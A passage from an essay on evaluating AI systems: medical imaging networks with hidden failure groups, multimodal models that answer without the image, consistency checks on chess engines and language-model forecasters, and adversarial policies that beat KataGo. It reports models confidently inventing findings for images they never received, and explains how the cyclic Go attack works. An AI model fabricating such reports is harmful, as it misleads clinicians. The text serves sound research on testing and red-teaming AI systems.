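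The researchers chose that operating point after seeing the answers, so a new hospital would need its own labelled cases to find the right one. It would also have to check X-rays the network had classified as healthy, because all 30 alarms at Stanford were correct and a doctor who checked only those would have found no errors.

### Planned subgroups and a missed fracture

A radiologist divided the 200 Adelaide fractures by type before looking at the errors. The researchers also compared men with women and younger patients with older ones. They had no data on race or the exact scanner models, although hospital variables like the scanner can account for much of a network's apparent skill. The table groups the results by how far the broken pieces had moved apart.

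| Displacement | Fractures | Network's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Mild | 61 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| Moderate | 56 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Severe | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

These results are not alarming, because the network did worse than the radiologists only on subtle fractures, and there were only nine of those. The figures are also rather noisy, since the radiologists oddly found severe displacement harder than subtle displacement.

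Yet the network missed an obviously displaced fracture that a person would hardly overlook. The fracture must have belonged to either the moderate or the severe group, and both have a reported AUC of 1.000. It must have scored below the 0.62 threshold, while the network's one false alarm, on a healthy hip, must have scored above that threshold. At least one healthy hip therefore scored higher than the fracture, so the AUC for the fracture's group can't have been exactly 1.

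The AUC of 1.000 is rounded. If the researchers compared the 74 severely displaced fractures with all 200 healthy hips, there were 14,800 pairs. One pair in the wrong order gives an AUC of 0.99993, which a table with three decimals shows as 1.000. Seven such pairs would give the same rounded figure. A reviewer who wants to know whether a system misses fractures in a subgroup should therefore ask how many it missed at the operating point the hospital will use.

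The reason the network missed this fracture is uncertain. A heat map suggested that the network relies on a smooth curve along the inner side of the hip, which displaced pieces of bone can mimic by chance. But a heat map is weak evidence, and the researchers accept that they can't determine the reason from one error.

### What reading the errors revealed

On the 400 X-rays, the network missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm. A radiologist who examined all ten errors noticed that unusual-looking bones came up too often. The researchers then searched the whole set for similar bones and found six hips with either Paget's disease, which makes bone grow back thick and misshapen, or a severe deformity at the top of the thigh bone. The network was wrong on three of the six.

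Its error rate was therefore 50% on these hips and 2.5% overall. Put another way, 1.5% of the cases produced 30% of the errors.

None of the planned subgroups had separated these patients from the rest. The radiologist had listed features that matter in treating a fracture, such as where the bone has broken and how far the pieces have moved, but the errors seemed to depend on the condition of the bone before it broke. The list could have included Paget's disease, and future auditors will probably add it, but no list can cover every condition that might cause a network to make errors. Expert knowledge was still needed, because someone without medical training might not have recognised what the three hips had in common.

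This is some evidence that an accurate system can fail in ways that expert-style checks miss. The evidence would be stronger if it included the radiologists' error rate on the same six hips, since Paget's disease may confuse people too.

Six hips are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, since three errors in six are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The researchers also defined the group after seeing the errors, and anyone who studies ten errors long enough will find something several of them share. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues argue that the purpose of an audit is to discover possible sources of harm, not to demonstrate a statistically robust effect. Liu and colleagues agree, and add that auditors should then use a larger sample to confirm what they find.

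The reply is fair, and the evidence is stronger than the objection implies. If ten errors fell at random among 400 X-rays, the chance that a given group of six would contain at least three of them would be about 1 in 4,600. Even if the radiologist could have noticed any of a hundred such groups, the chance of such a coincidence would be about 2%. The calculation is rough, because the researchers had some freedom in deciding which bones counted as abnormal. Still, the pattern is probably real, although the figure of 50% could be far off.

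Confirming it looks feasible. By the rule of three, 60 abnormal hips without an error would put the error rate below 5%. The 400 X-rays came from a set of 4,577, which would include about 70 abnormal hips if they are equally common there. In the meantime, a hospital could send patients with deformed hips straight to a radiologist, which would add little work because there are few of them. It couldn't do the same for fractures like the displaced one, because nobody knows which other fractures resemble it.

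### Hidden stratification

The abnormal hips are an example of hidden stratification, in which the data contain unlabelled groups of cases that a system may handle much worse than the rest. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that a label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different and need different treatment.

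A clear medical example is a network that recognised collapsed lungs partly by the chest drain used to treat them. A radiologist reading the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, and then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was present. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on people doctors had already treated.

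Rare groups are especially at risk. In an experiment with everyday pictures, the researchers removed three quarters of the dolphins from a network's training data. Its accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%, but on dolphins it fell from 78% to 64%.

Labelling subgroups in advance finds only the kinds of case somebody thought of. Reading the errors avoids that limit, but it can miss very rare groups and depends on the reader noticing what the errors have in common. Software can help by sorting cases into clusters according to the network's internal features, so people can inspect the clusters with many errors. This worked for the collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 17% of cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of cases in the low-error cluster. It didn't work on a collection of bone and joint X-rays, where the two clusters contained almost the same mix of cases.

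Planned subgroups are more useful in a large sample. The same 2020 study tested the Adelaide hip network on 643 fractures. Its sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 90.0% on subtle fractures and 91.1% on fractures across the neck of the thigh bone. The differences in sensitivity were statistically significant but the differences in AUC were not, so the 2022 table may have looked reassuring partly because it listed AUCs. The larger sample also gives context for the displaced fracture, since the network missed only about one of 228 severely displaced fractures.

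Some groups are hard to find because hospital records don't describe them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that networks can fail because of subtle differences in how a machine captured the image. Clustering may not reveal these cases, because training tends to make a network's internal features insensitive to such differences. Groups can also overlap, so errors linked to one may be due to another. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* analyses several groups at once to account for this. In mammograms, distorted breast tissue raised the risk that a network would miss an abnormality, even after the researchers allowed for breast density, race and age.

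### Right answers without the image

Auditors who read only a system's errors will miss right answers that it reached in the wrong way. Liu and colleagues count such an answer as an error if the process behind it is clearly flawed, because the flaw suggests that mistakes will follow. Auditors can look for these answers by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Researchers have recently done this with multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text and now get high scores on medical exams.

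In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research gave six models multiple-choice questions from two medical journals. Each question had a short case description and at least one image, such as a scan or a photograph of the skin. When the researchers removed the images, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. Answering correctly without the images is not necessarily a fault, because the case description sometimes gives the diagnosis away and a good doctor might also do well without them.

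The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer properly without the image. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% without it because it usually declined to answer, which is the better response. The researchers then altered the options as well, with these results for GPT-5:

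| Change to the options | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Shuffled | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| One wrong option replaced by "Unknown" | 71.7% | 42.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Shuffling the answer options shouldn't affect accuracy. Without the image, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly after shuffling, perhaps because it had partly memorised them. With the image, it answered eight more correctly, which could easily be chance. So these results don't show that shuffling lowers GPT-5's accuracy when it has all the information.

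In the last row, the wrong options were replaced with irrelevant ones. Without the image, GPT-5 then did no better than guessing, so its earlier success must have depended on the original options. It may have seen the questions during training, or exploited exam writers' habit of choosing wrong answers that resemble the right one. With the image, the same change raised its score to 90.9%, so GPT-5 was clearly using the image too.

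Gu and colleagues also took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Both models often chose the answer that matched the new image, but much less reliably than with the original. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

Models released a few months later had the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. In a separate test, leading models confidently described missing images more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing images, it often reported serious conditions such as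 melanoma or a heart attack. If an upload failed in a clinic, a doctor could receive a detailed report on a scan that never reached the model.

The researchers also trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. Without seeing the X-rays, it beat all the leading multimodal models on new questions from that benchmark and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

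To get a fairer test, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions. GPT-5.1's score fell from 65.5% to 41.1% on a benchmark of expert medical questions and from 61.5% to 15.4% on one about microscope images. The 15.4% score is below the 20% that guessing would give, which suggests the method is too harsh. It removes questions that a model guessed correctly without the image and keeps those whose wording points to a wrong answer. The researchers advise using the new scores only to compare the three models with one another, and they don't claim the models never use images.

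### Swapping the image or the correct answer

Removing an image shows how well a model can answer without it, but not whether the model uses the image when it has one. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) swapped images instead. They asked openly available models whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, then substituted another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite. A model that read every X-ray correctly would change its answer after each swap.

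Google's Gemma-4-26B changed only 54% of its correct answers when given a new X-ray with a different correct answer. It also changed 22% of them when the new X-ray had the same correct answer as the old one, so some of the changes had nothing to do with the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question, so it would have scored 100% on one part of the benchmark, where every finding was present. None of these models outperformed specialists. On 200 cases with equal numbers of yes and no answers, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the models scored between 50% and 73%.

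A model that ignores the image can also look reliable, because nothing in the image can change its answer. *PSF-Med* (2026) describes a medical model, MedGemma-27B, that seldom changed its answer when researchers reworded the question. But 84% to 89% of its answers stayed the same without the image, so some of its consistency may have come from relying on the text.

Questions without images need a different test. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 68 exam questions with "None of the other answers", which became the correct choice. A clinician checked each question.

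| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.7% |

The two models with the smallest losses, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the only reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Bedi and colleagues take the losses as a sign that the models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. Exam technique could also explain part of the losses. *None of the Others* (2025), which introduced this test on general exams, suggests that models learn in training that such an option is rarely correct. Medical students may have learned the same thing, but Bedi and colleagues didn't give them the altered questions.

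### Newer models

All six models in that table are now old, and newer ones do better on the exams themselves. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and Lasik, 2026) tested models on questions with images from the exams that Polish doctors and dentists take to become specialists. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 beat the approximate human score. But the models still gained more from the question's text than from the image, and they scored above chance when they saw only the answer options.

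Some of a medical system's advantage over specialists may come from having memorised the test questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) measured how well 12 models could reconstruct the text of medical exam questions. On average, their reconstructions were 7.8 percentage points more faithful for questions they had answered correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna's reconstructions were 26.9% faithful for questions it got right and 17.1% for those it got wrong. Memorisation could explain this gap, but so could differences in how common the diseases are, since a model that has read more about a disease will find questions about it easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

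Models may also respond too little to changes in a patient's details. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers edited medically relevant parts of exam questions. Across 14 models, 72.9% of the edits changed neither the answer nor the written reasoning. The problem is smaller than this figure suggests, because two clinicians found that the original answer was still defensible after nearly all the edits behind it.

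It's unclear how the GPT-6 models would do on these tests. A hospital considering one could find out by testing it on a few hundred of its own past cases, which are unlikely to have been in the training data if the hospital has never published them. Asadi and colleagues recommend private tests for this reason. The hospital should run each case with and without the image and compare the answers case by case, as *JMed48k* (2026) does with 2,579 questions from Japanese licensing exams. If removing the images turns 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, the average score stays the same even though the images affected 40 answers.

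## Testing judgments that no expert can grade

A hospital can grade a model's answers on past cases because doctors eventually found out what was wrong with most of those patients. But there are some judgments nobody can grade. No grandmaster can tell whether a chess program that beats every grandmaster is right to rate a position as slightly better for White, and nobody can yet grade a forecast for 2035. A reviewer can still catch some mistakes by asking related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent, or by training a second program to search for situations in which the first one fails.

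### Answers that have to fit together

Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage, so the second figure must be at least as high as the first. At least one of the forecasts is wrong, and someone who knows nothing about football can see that.

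Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general test. A consistency check relies on a rule of the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

The x's are questions and the y's are their true answers, which the reviewer doesn't need to know. P is a relation between the questions, such as "the first event can't happen without the second", and a person can verify that it holds. Q is a relation that must then hold between the true answers, such as "the second probability is at least as high as the first". If the system's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong.

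A consistency check doesn't show which answer is wrong. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) imagine a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The obvious repair is to set both to 45%. If the true figures are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the repair makes it wrong.

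### Four rules for a chess engine

Fluri and his co-authors tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far above human level. Leela scores a position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). They altered positions in four ways that shouldn't affect the score, and counted how often the score changed anyway.

| Change | Why the score should stay the same | Boards | Shift above 0.05 | Shift above 0.5 |
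|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | Direction doesn't matter without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | The score already assumes best play | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | The player has no choice | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | Each side now faces what the other faced | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

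A shift of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win, and 0.09% of the rotated boards is about 180 positions. Some of the errors were very large. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move that allowed White to checkmate. Leela's estimate for the position after that move was 0%.

The problem is less serious than the 20.2% figure suggests. For the rotation test, the researchers generated boards with four random pieces on each side and no pawns, and such positions are rare in master games. They also recorded the largest difference among several orientations of each board, so one odd score was enough to produce a large difference. On positions from real games, swapping the two sides shifted the score by more than 0.05 only 0.4% of the time. The large shifts are better evidence of a fault, because a small margin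 of error can't explain a shift of 0.5.

More search reduced Leela's failures, but slowly. With eight times as much search, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the shift. The relationship was close to a power law, in which each further eightfold increase brings the same proportional drop. If that pattern continued, making failures a hundred times rarer would take between 160 and 6,100 times as much search.

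The researchers also replaced random sampling with an adversarial search, using a genetic algorithm that keeps the boards with the biggest inconsistencies, varies them slightly, and repeats. With Leela searching 1,600 positions per evaluation, shifts above 0.75 appeared on 0.09% of the boards it found, nine times as often as on random ones. Shifts above 0.05 were less common than on random boards (8.9% against 15.0%), presumably because the algorithm was optimising for the worst cases. A failure rate from such a search reflects how good the search is, so it can't be used to predict how often an engine errs in ordinary games.

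Stockfish, another superhuman engine, also occasionally broke each of the four rules. The researchers tested a version that evaluates positions with a neural network and one that uses an older evaluation written by hand by chess experts. Both versions failed, so an engine can contradict itself even when its evaluation uses only features that people chose.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

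Probabilities have to obey more rules than chess scores do, which gives a reviewer more to check. Suppose someone asks a forecaster four separate questions about a recession next year and a change of government at the next election:

- The chance of a recession is 40%.
- The chance of a new government is 50%.
- If there is a recession, the chance of a new government is 75%.
- If there is a new government, the chance of a recession is 30%.

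Each answer looks reasonable alone, but the first and third imply a 0.40 × 0.75 = 30% chance of both events, while the second and fourth imply 0.50 × 0.30 = 15%. Bayes' rule requires the two products to be equal, so at least one of the four answers is wrong.

Fluri and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 this test and three easier ones, and counted how often the contradiction exceeded a fixed threshold. On their scale for Bayes' rule, the example above scores 0.39, which is above the threshold of 0.2.

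| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question must not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities can only rise, or only fall, over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much better on the first three checks and only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Telling it to write out the opposite question before answering cut its failures on the first check from 10.9% to 2.9%, but didn't make it more consistent in general, since its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

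Those models are now very old, but later ones have the same problem. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured contradictions by how much money someone could make from them. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a bettor can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, whoever wins. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, their measure of this guaranteed profit is

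V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The inconsistency score is zero when p and q, the forecasts for an event and its opposite, add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score 0.010, while 89% and 1% score 0.057, although both sums are ten points away from 100%. The second pair is worse because the forecaster gave a 1% chance to something that, going by its other forecast, is 11% likely.

Paleka and his co-authors counted a violation when V reached 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the test on opposites for 58% of question pairs from forecasting websites and 52% of pairs based on news articles.

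In the newest of these experiments, Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026. The model could search the web. Its probabilities for an outcome and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100% (an average squared error of 0.047). By contrast, most language models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) rarely broke similar rules when the outcomes belonged to one event. They may have done better because they could consider all the outcomes together, whereas the GPT-5.1 forecaster answered each question separately.

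### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Contradictions would be most useful if reviewers could also use them to decide which forecaster to believe. Paleka's group compared its consistency scores with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25.

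A check on conditional probabilities worked best. Across the forecasters tested, its violations correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other. The simple check on opposites was unreliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, which explains some of the correlation. But errors on a general-knowledge exam correlated with the Brier score at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the best consistency check seems to add some information. The evidence comes from a few models, all from 2024 or earlier.

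Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate or obey the other rules. Yuan and colleagues had more success by training a small language model to read the forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. This reduced contradictions by 82% to 90%, depending on the rule, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When they left out the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. A language model without this training removed every contradiction, but its forecasts were 4% worse than the originals.

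Contradictions are therefore more useful as a warning than as a target. They can also be found immediately, which matters most for forecasts of distant events. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, so anyone can use them to compare forecasters years before the outcomes are known.

### Bail and human rights cases

Nobody can fully grade a program's bail decisions either, because we can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But a defendant with a worse criminal record shouldn't have a better chance of bail if everything else is the same. Fluri and colleagues took 1,560 defendants' records from data about the COMPAS reoffending tool and made ten altered versions of each, changing the number of earlier crimes or switching the current charge between a minor and a serious offence. Then they asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to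 grant bail.

In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it when the record was worse. One defendant who was refused bail would have been granted it with an additional crime on the record. The model contradicted itself less than it did on forecasts, probably because each record contained only a few facts and a simple rule could cover them. A simple rule can pass this test perfectly and still be unjust, as a program that detains everyone would.

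The researchers' other legal experiment shows that a reviewer's findings can depend heavily on which fact they test. The model in this experiment predicts whether a case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording one fact at random seldom changed the prediction. But when the researchers reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed to "violation". Only 7% of predictions changed in the other direction.

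None of these experiments gave people the same tests. Human judges and forecasters also contradict themselves, so the results show that the models make certain mistakes but don't show whether they make more of them than the people they might replace.

### A weak Go program that beats KataGo

A consistency check depends on somebody thinking of the right rule, but an adversarial search needs only a way to recognise failure, such as the final result of a game.

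In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround the most territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program to beat KataGo.

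Their attacker trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to see how it would respond, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but it couldn't see the numbers inside the network. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to end the game too early under the scoring rules for computers. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a second attacker, which found a more interesting way to win.

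The attacker begins by building a small group of stones in an area that KataGo will try to control. KataGo surrounds the group with a closed ring of its own stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo could easily save its stones at this stage, but it plays elsewhere, and the attacker fills the last empty points and captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. This estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

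The cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the Go program KataGo at 4,096 visits, meaning that KataGo considered about that many positions before each move. At that setting, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the attacker is a terrible Go player that loses to amateurs, and professionals, who lose to KataGo, would beat it easily.

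People can use the attack too, because it is a general plan rather than an exact sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several other top programs.

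Go players had been studying with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. Strong players had little reason to try a plan that is hopeless against a competent human, so reviewing KataGo's moves in sensible games was unlikely to reveal the weakness.

KataGo had rarely encountered such positions either. In a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, its developer, David Wu, estimated that rings of this kind had appeared in far fewer than a few tenths of a percent of its practice games. That was too rare for the network to learn a general method for handling rings. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that deliberately builds one.

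### Three defences that failed

From December 2022, KataGo's developer trained it on the kind of positions it misjudged, starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with cyclic groups and later raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same plan.

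Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two other defences. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program learned to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, which can compare distant points on the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network combined information from small neighbouring areas, which might have made a large ring hard to recognise.

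For each defence, the researchers trained new attackers against the finished program.

| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on cyclic positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

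All these attacks were cyclic except the one that won 91% of games, which the researchers call the gift attack. In it, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't take one back, because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, an article about the same research, suggested that the network hadn't learned when this rule matters because it almost never does.

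The programs learned to resist the attacks they had practised against, but not the general strategy behind them. The new attackers made the ring longer or arranged the stones inside it differently. People barely notice these changes and find every version equally easy to stop, but for the programs they were new problems. Because the transformer failed too, convolutional networks were probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that practises against itself has little incentive to explore strange positions.

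The attacker also has the advantage of adapting to a finished program. The attacker that won 81% of games needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat, and the gift attacker needed about 6%. But within the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, which limited how many kinds of attack the program could practise against.

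The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, and they recommend finding more efficient ways to generate them.

### Go programs in 2026

Researchers have since made some progress with the network's design. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a program that combines convolutional and transformer layers. A cyclic attacker that beat standard programs about 70% of the time succeeded much less often against this one. But Tseng and colleagues note that the design was still vulnerable to some known cyclic positions. Resisting an existing attacker is also an easier test than resisting a newly trained one.

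KataGo now offers transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but doesn't mention cyclic attacks. The change may not have solved that problem, since Tseng's transformer lost 78% of its games to a cyclic attacker. But the new networks are much stronger, so a new attack on them would be more informative than the results from 2024.

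KataGo is still formidable in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). But Shin had a two-stone head start, and in the deciding game he had five hours to think, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. That game was a quiet contest for territory and showed no sign of a cyclic attack. By contrast, a researcher who knew how to use that attack had beaten an earlier version of KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start.

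### Consistent mistakes and approximate rules

A system can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. An engine that scored every chess position as 0 would satisfy all four consistency rules for chess, and a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of Paleka's tests. More realistically, a system may make the same mistake on every version of a question. By default, KataGo averages its network's preferred moves over rotations and reflections of the board, which should help it on the rotation test. But averaging won't correct the error if the network misjudges a ring in every orientation.

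A different check could have exposed the cyclic weakness. If KataGo really had a 99% chance of winning and then played the best moves, its opponent couldn't turn the game around in a single turn. The sudden collapse in its estimate shows that the earlier figure was badly wrong, as Leela's was before the rook move. A reviewer could have found this error without knowing any Go strategy, but only by testing a position that contained a ring, so the choice of cases matters as much as the choice of rule.

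Some rules are also only approximately true. When an engine plays its recommended move, the game gets one move closer to its end and the outcome becomes a little more certain, so even an accurate score may change slightly. Fluri and colleagues put the effect at around 1/N, where N is the number of moves remaining, counting both players. With 40 left, that is 0.025, half the smallest shift in the chess table. The 19.5% of boards with shifts above 0.05 for this rule may therefore include some that are barely faults.

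Equivalent questions are harder to write in ordinary language than in chess. In one of the researchers' pairs of reworded questions, one version asks whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of world exports "by 2035" and the other asks whether they will do so "before 2035". Some readers would count a fall during 2035 under "by" but not under "before", so a forecaster could reasonably give slightly different answers. Reviewers who generate questions automatically should therefore check a sample by hand. Yuan and colleagues checked 150 groups of related questions that an AI judge had approved and found no mistakes. By the rule of three, no more than about 2% of the approved groups are likely to be faulty.

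Forecasts are also harder to test when they influence events. If customers hear that their bank has a 60% chance of failing, they may withdraw their money and make failure more likely. Two forecasts, one made before the announcement and one after, can then differ without either being mistaken.

### How much a rare failure matters

An adversary can find failures that ordinary users would almost never encounter. If a system fails on one case in 10,000, a reviewer who tests 1,000 random cases has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, while an attacker who knows how to trigger it can do so every time.

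The importance of such a fault therefore depends on who chooses the cases. Patients don't try to fool a fracture detector, so a hospital should care mainly about how often a failure will occur by chance, and whether new equipment or a different group of patients could make it more common. A bank's fraud detector faces people who will repeat whatever works. Even in the hospital, a rare failure is worth investigating if it could kill someone, and the failing case may be an extreme version of a more common problem. The evidence on the Go programs supports only the conclusion that they are excellent opponents for people who play normally and unreliable against anyone who has learned the trick.

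These flaws were easy to recognise once the searches had found them. An amateur can see that two chess boards show the same position turned around, and Tseng and colleagues describe the cyclic attack as simple enough to explain to a novice. A reviewer much weaker than the system can therefore still judge its failures if a program finds them first.

These flaws were easy to spot partly because of how the researchers looked for them. Consistency checks can find only errors that break a rule people can verify. The Go attackers could find any weakness that loses games, because the final score exposes it, but medical or financial advice may have no equivalent of a final score. If a superhuman system gives advice that is subtly bad in the same way every time, neither method will necessarily reveal it.

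## Reading the reasons a system gives

A system's stated reasons may reveal errors that consistency checks and adversarial searches miss. Language models will explain any answer on request, and reasoning models also write out their working. A reviewer can check these reasons as an argument, as an examiner checks a proof, and then it doesn't matter how the system found the answer. If the reviewer wants to learn the system's strategy, the reasons must also be faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced the answer.

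### Right answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested whether models that solve visual puzzles do so for the reasons the designers intended. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC collection. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids beside transformed versions of them, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple ideas, such as "inside and outside", and should be easy for people. In the text version, the digits 0 to 9 stand for the colours.

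Three reasoning models had to return both the new grid and the rule in words. The researchers called a rule intended if it captured the designers' idea, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. Four researchers separately classified the same 192 rules, and each pair agreed on 85% of them on average. For comparison, the researchers also classified rules that people had written in an earlier study. The table shows the rules behind correct grids, for models that had the text version and could run Python code.

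| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Without Python, o3 did slightly better, at 77.1%, which was a little higher than people scored. But about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. o3 gave both the right grid and the intended rule on 55% of the puzzles. People did so on about two thirds, if the rules that nobody could classify were like the rest.

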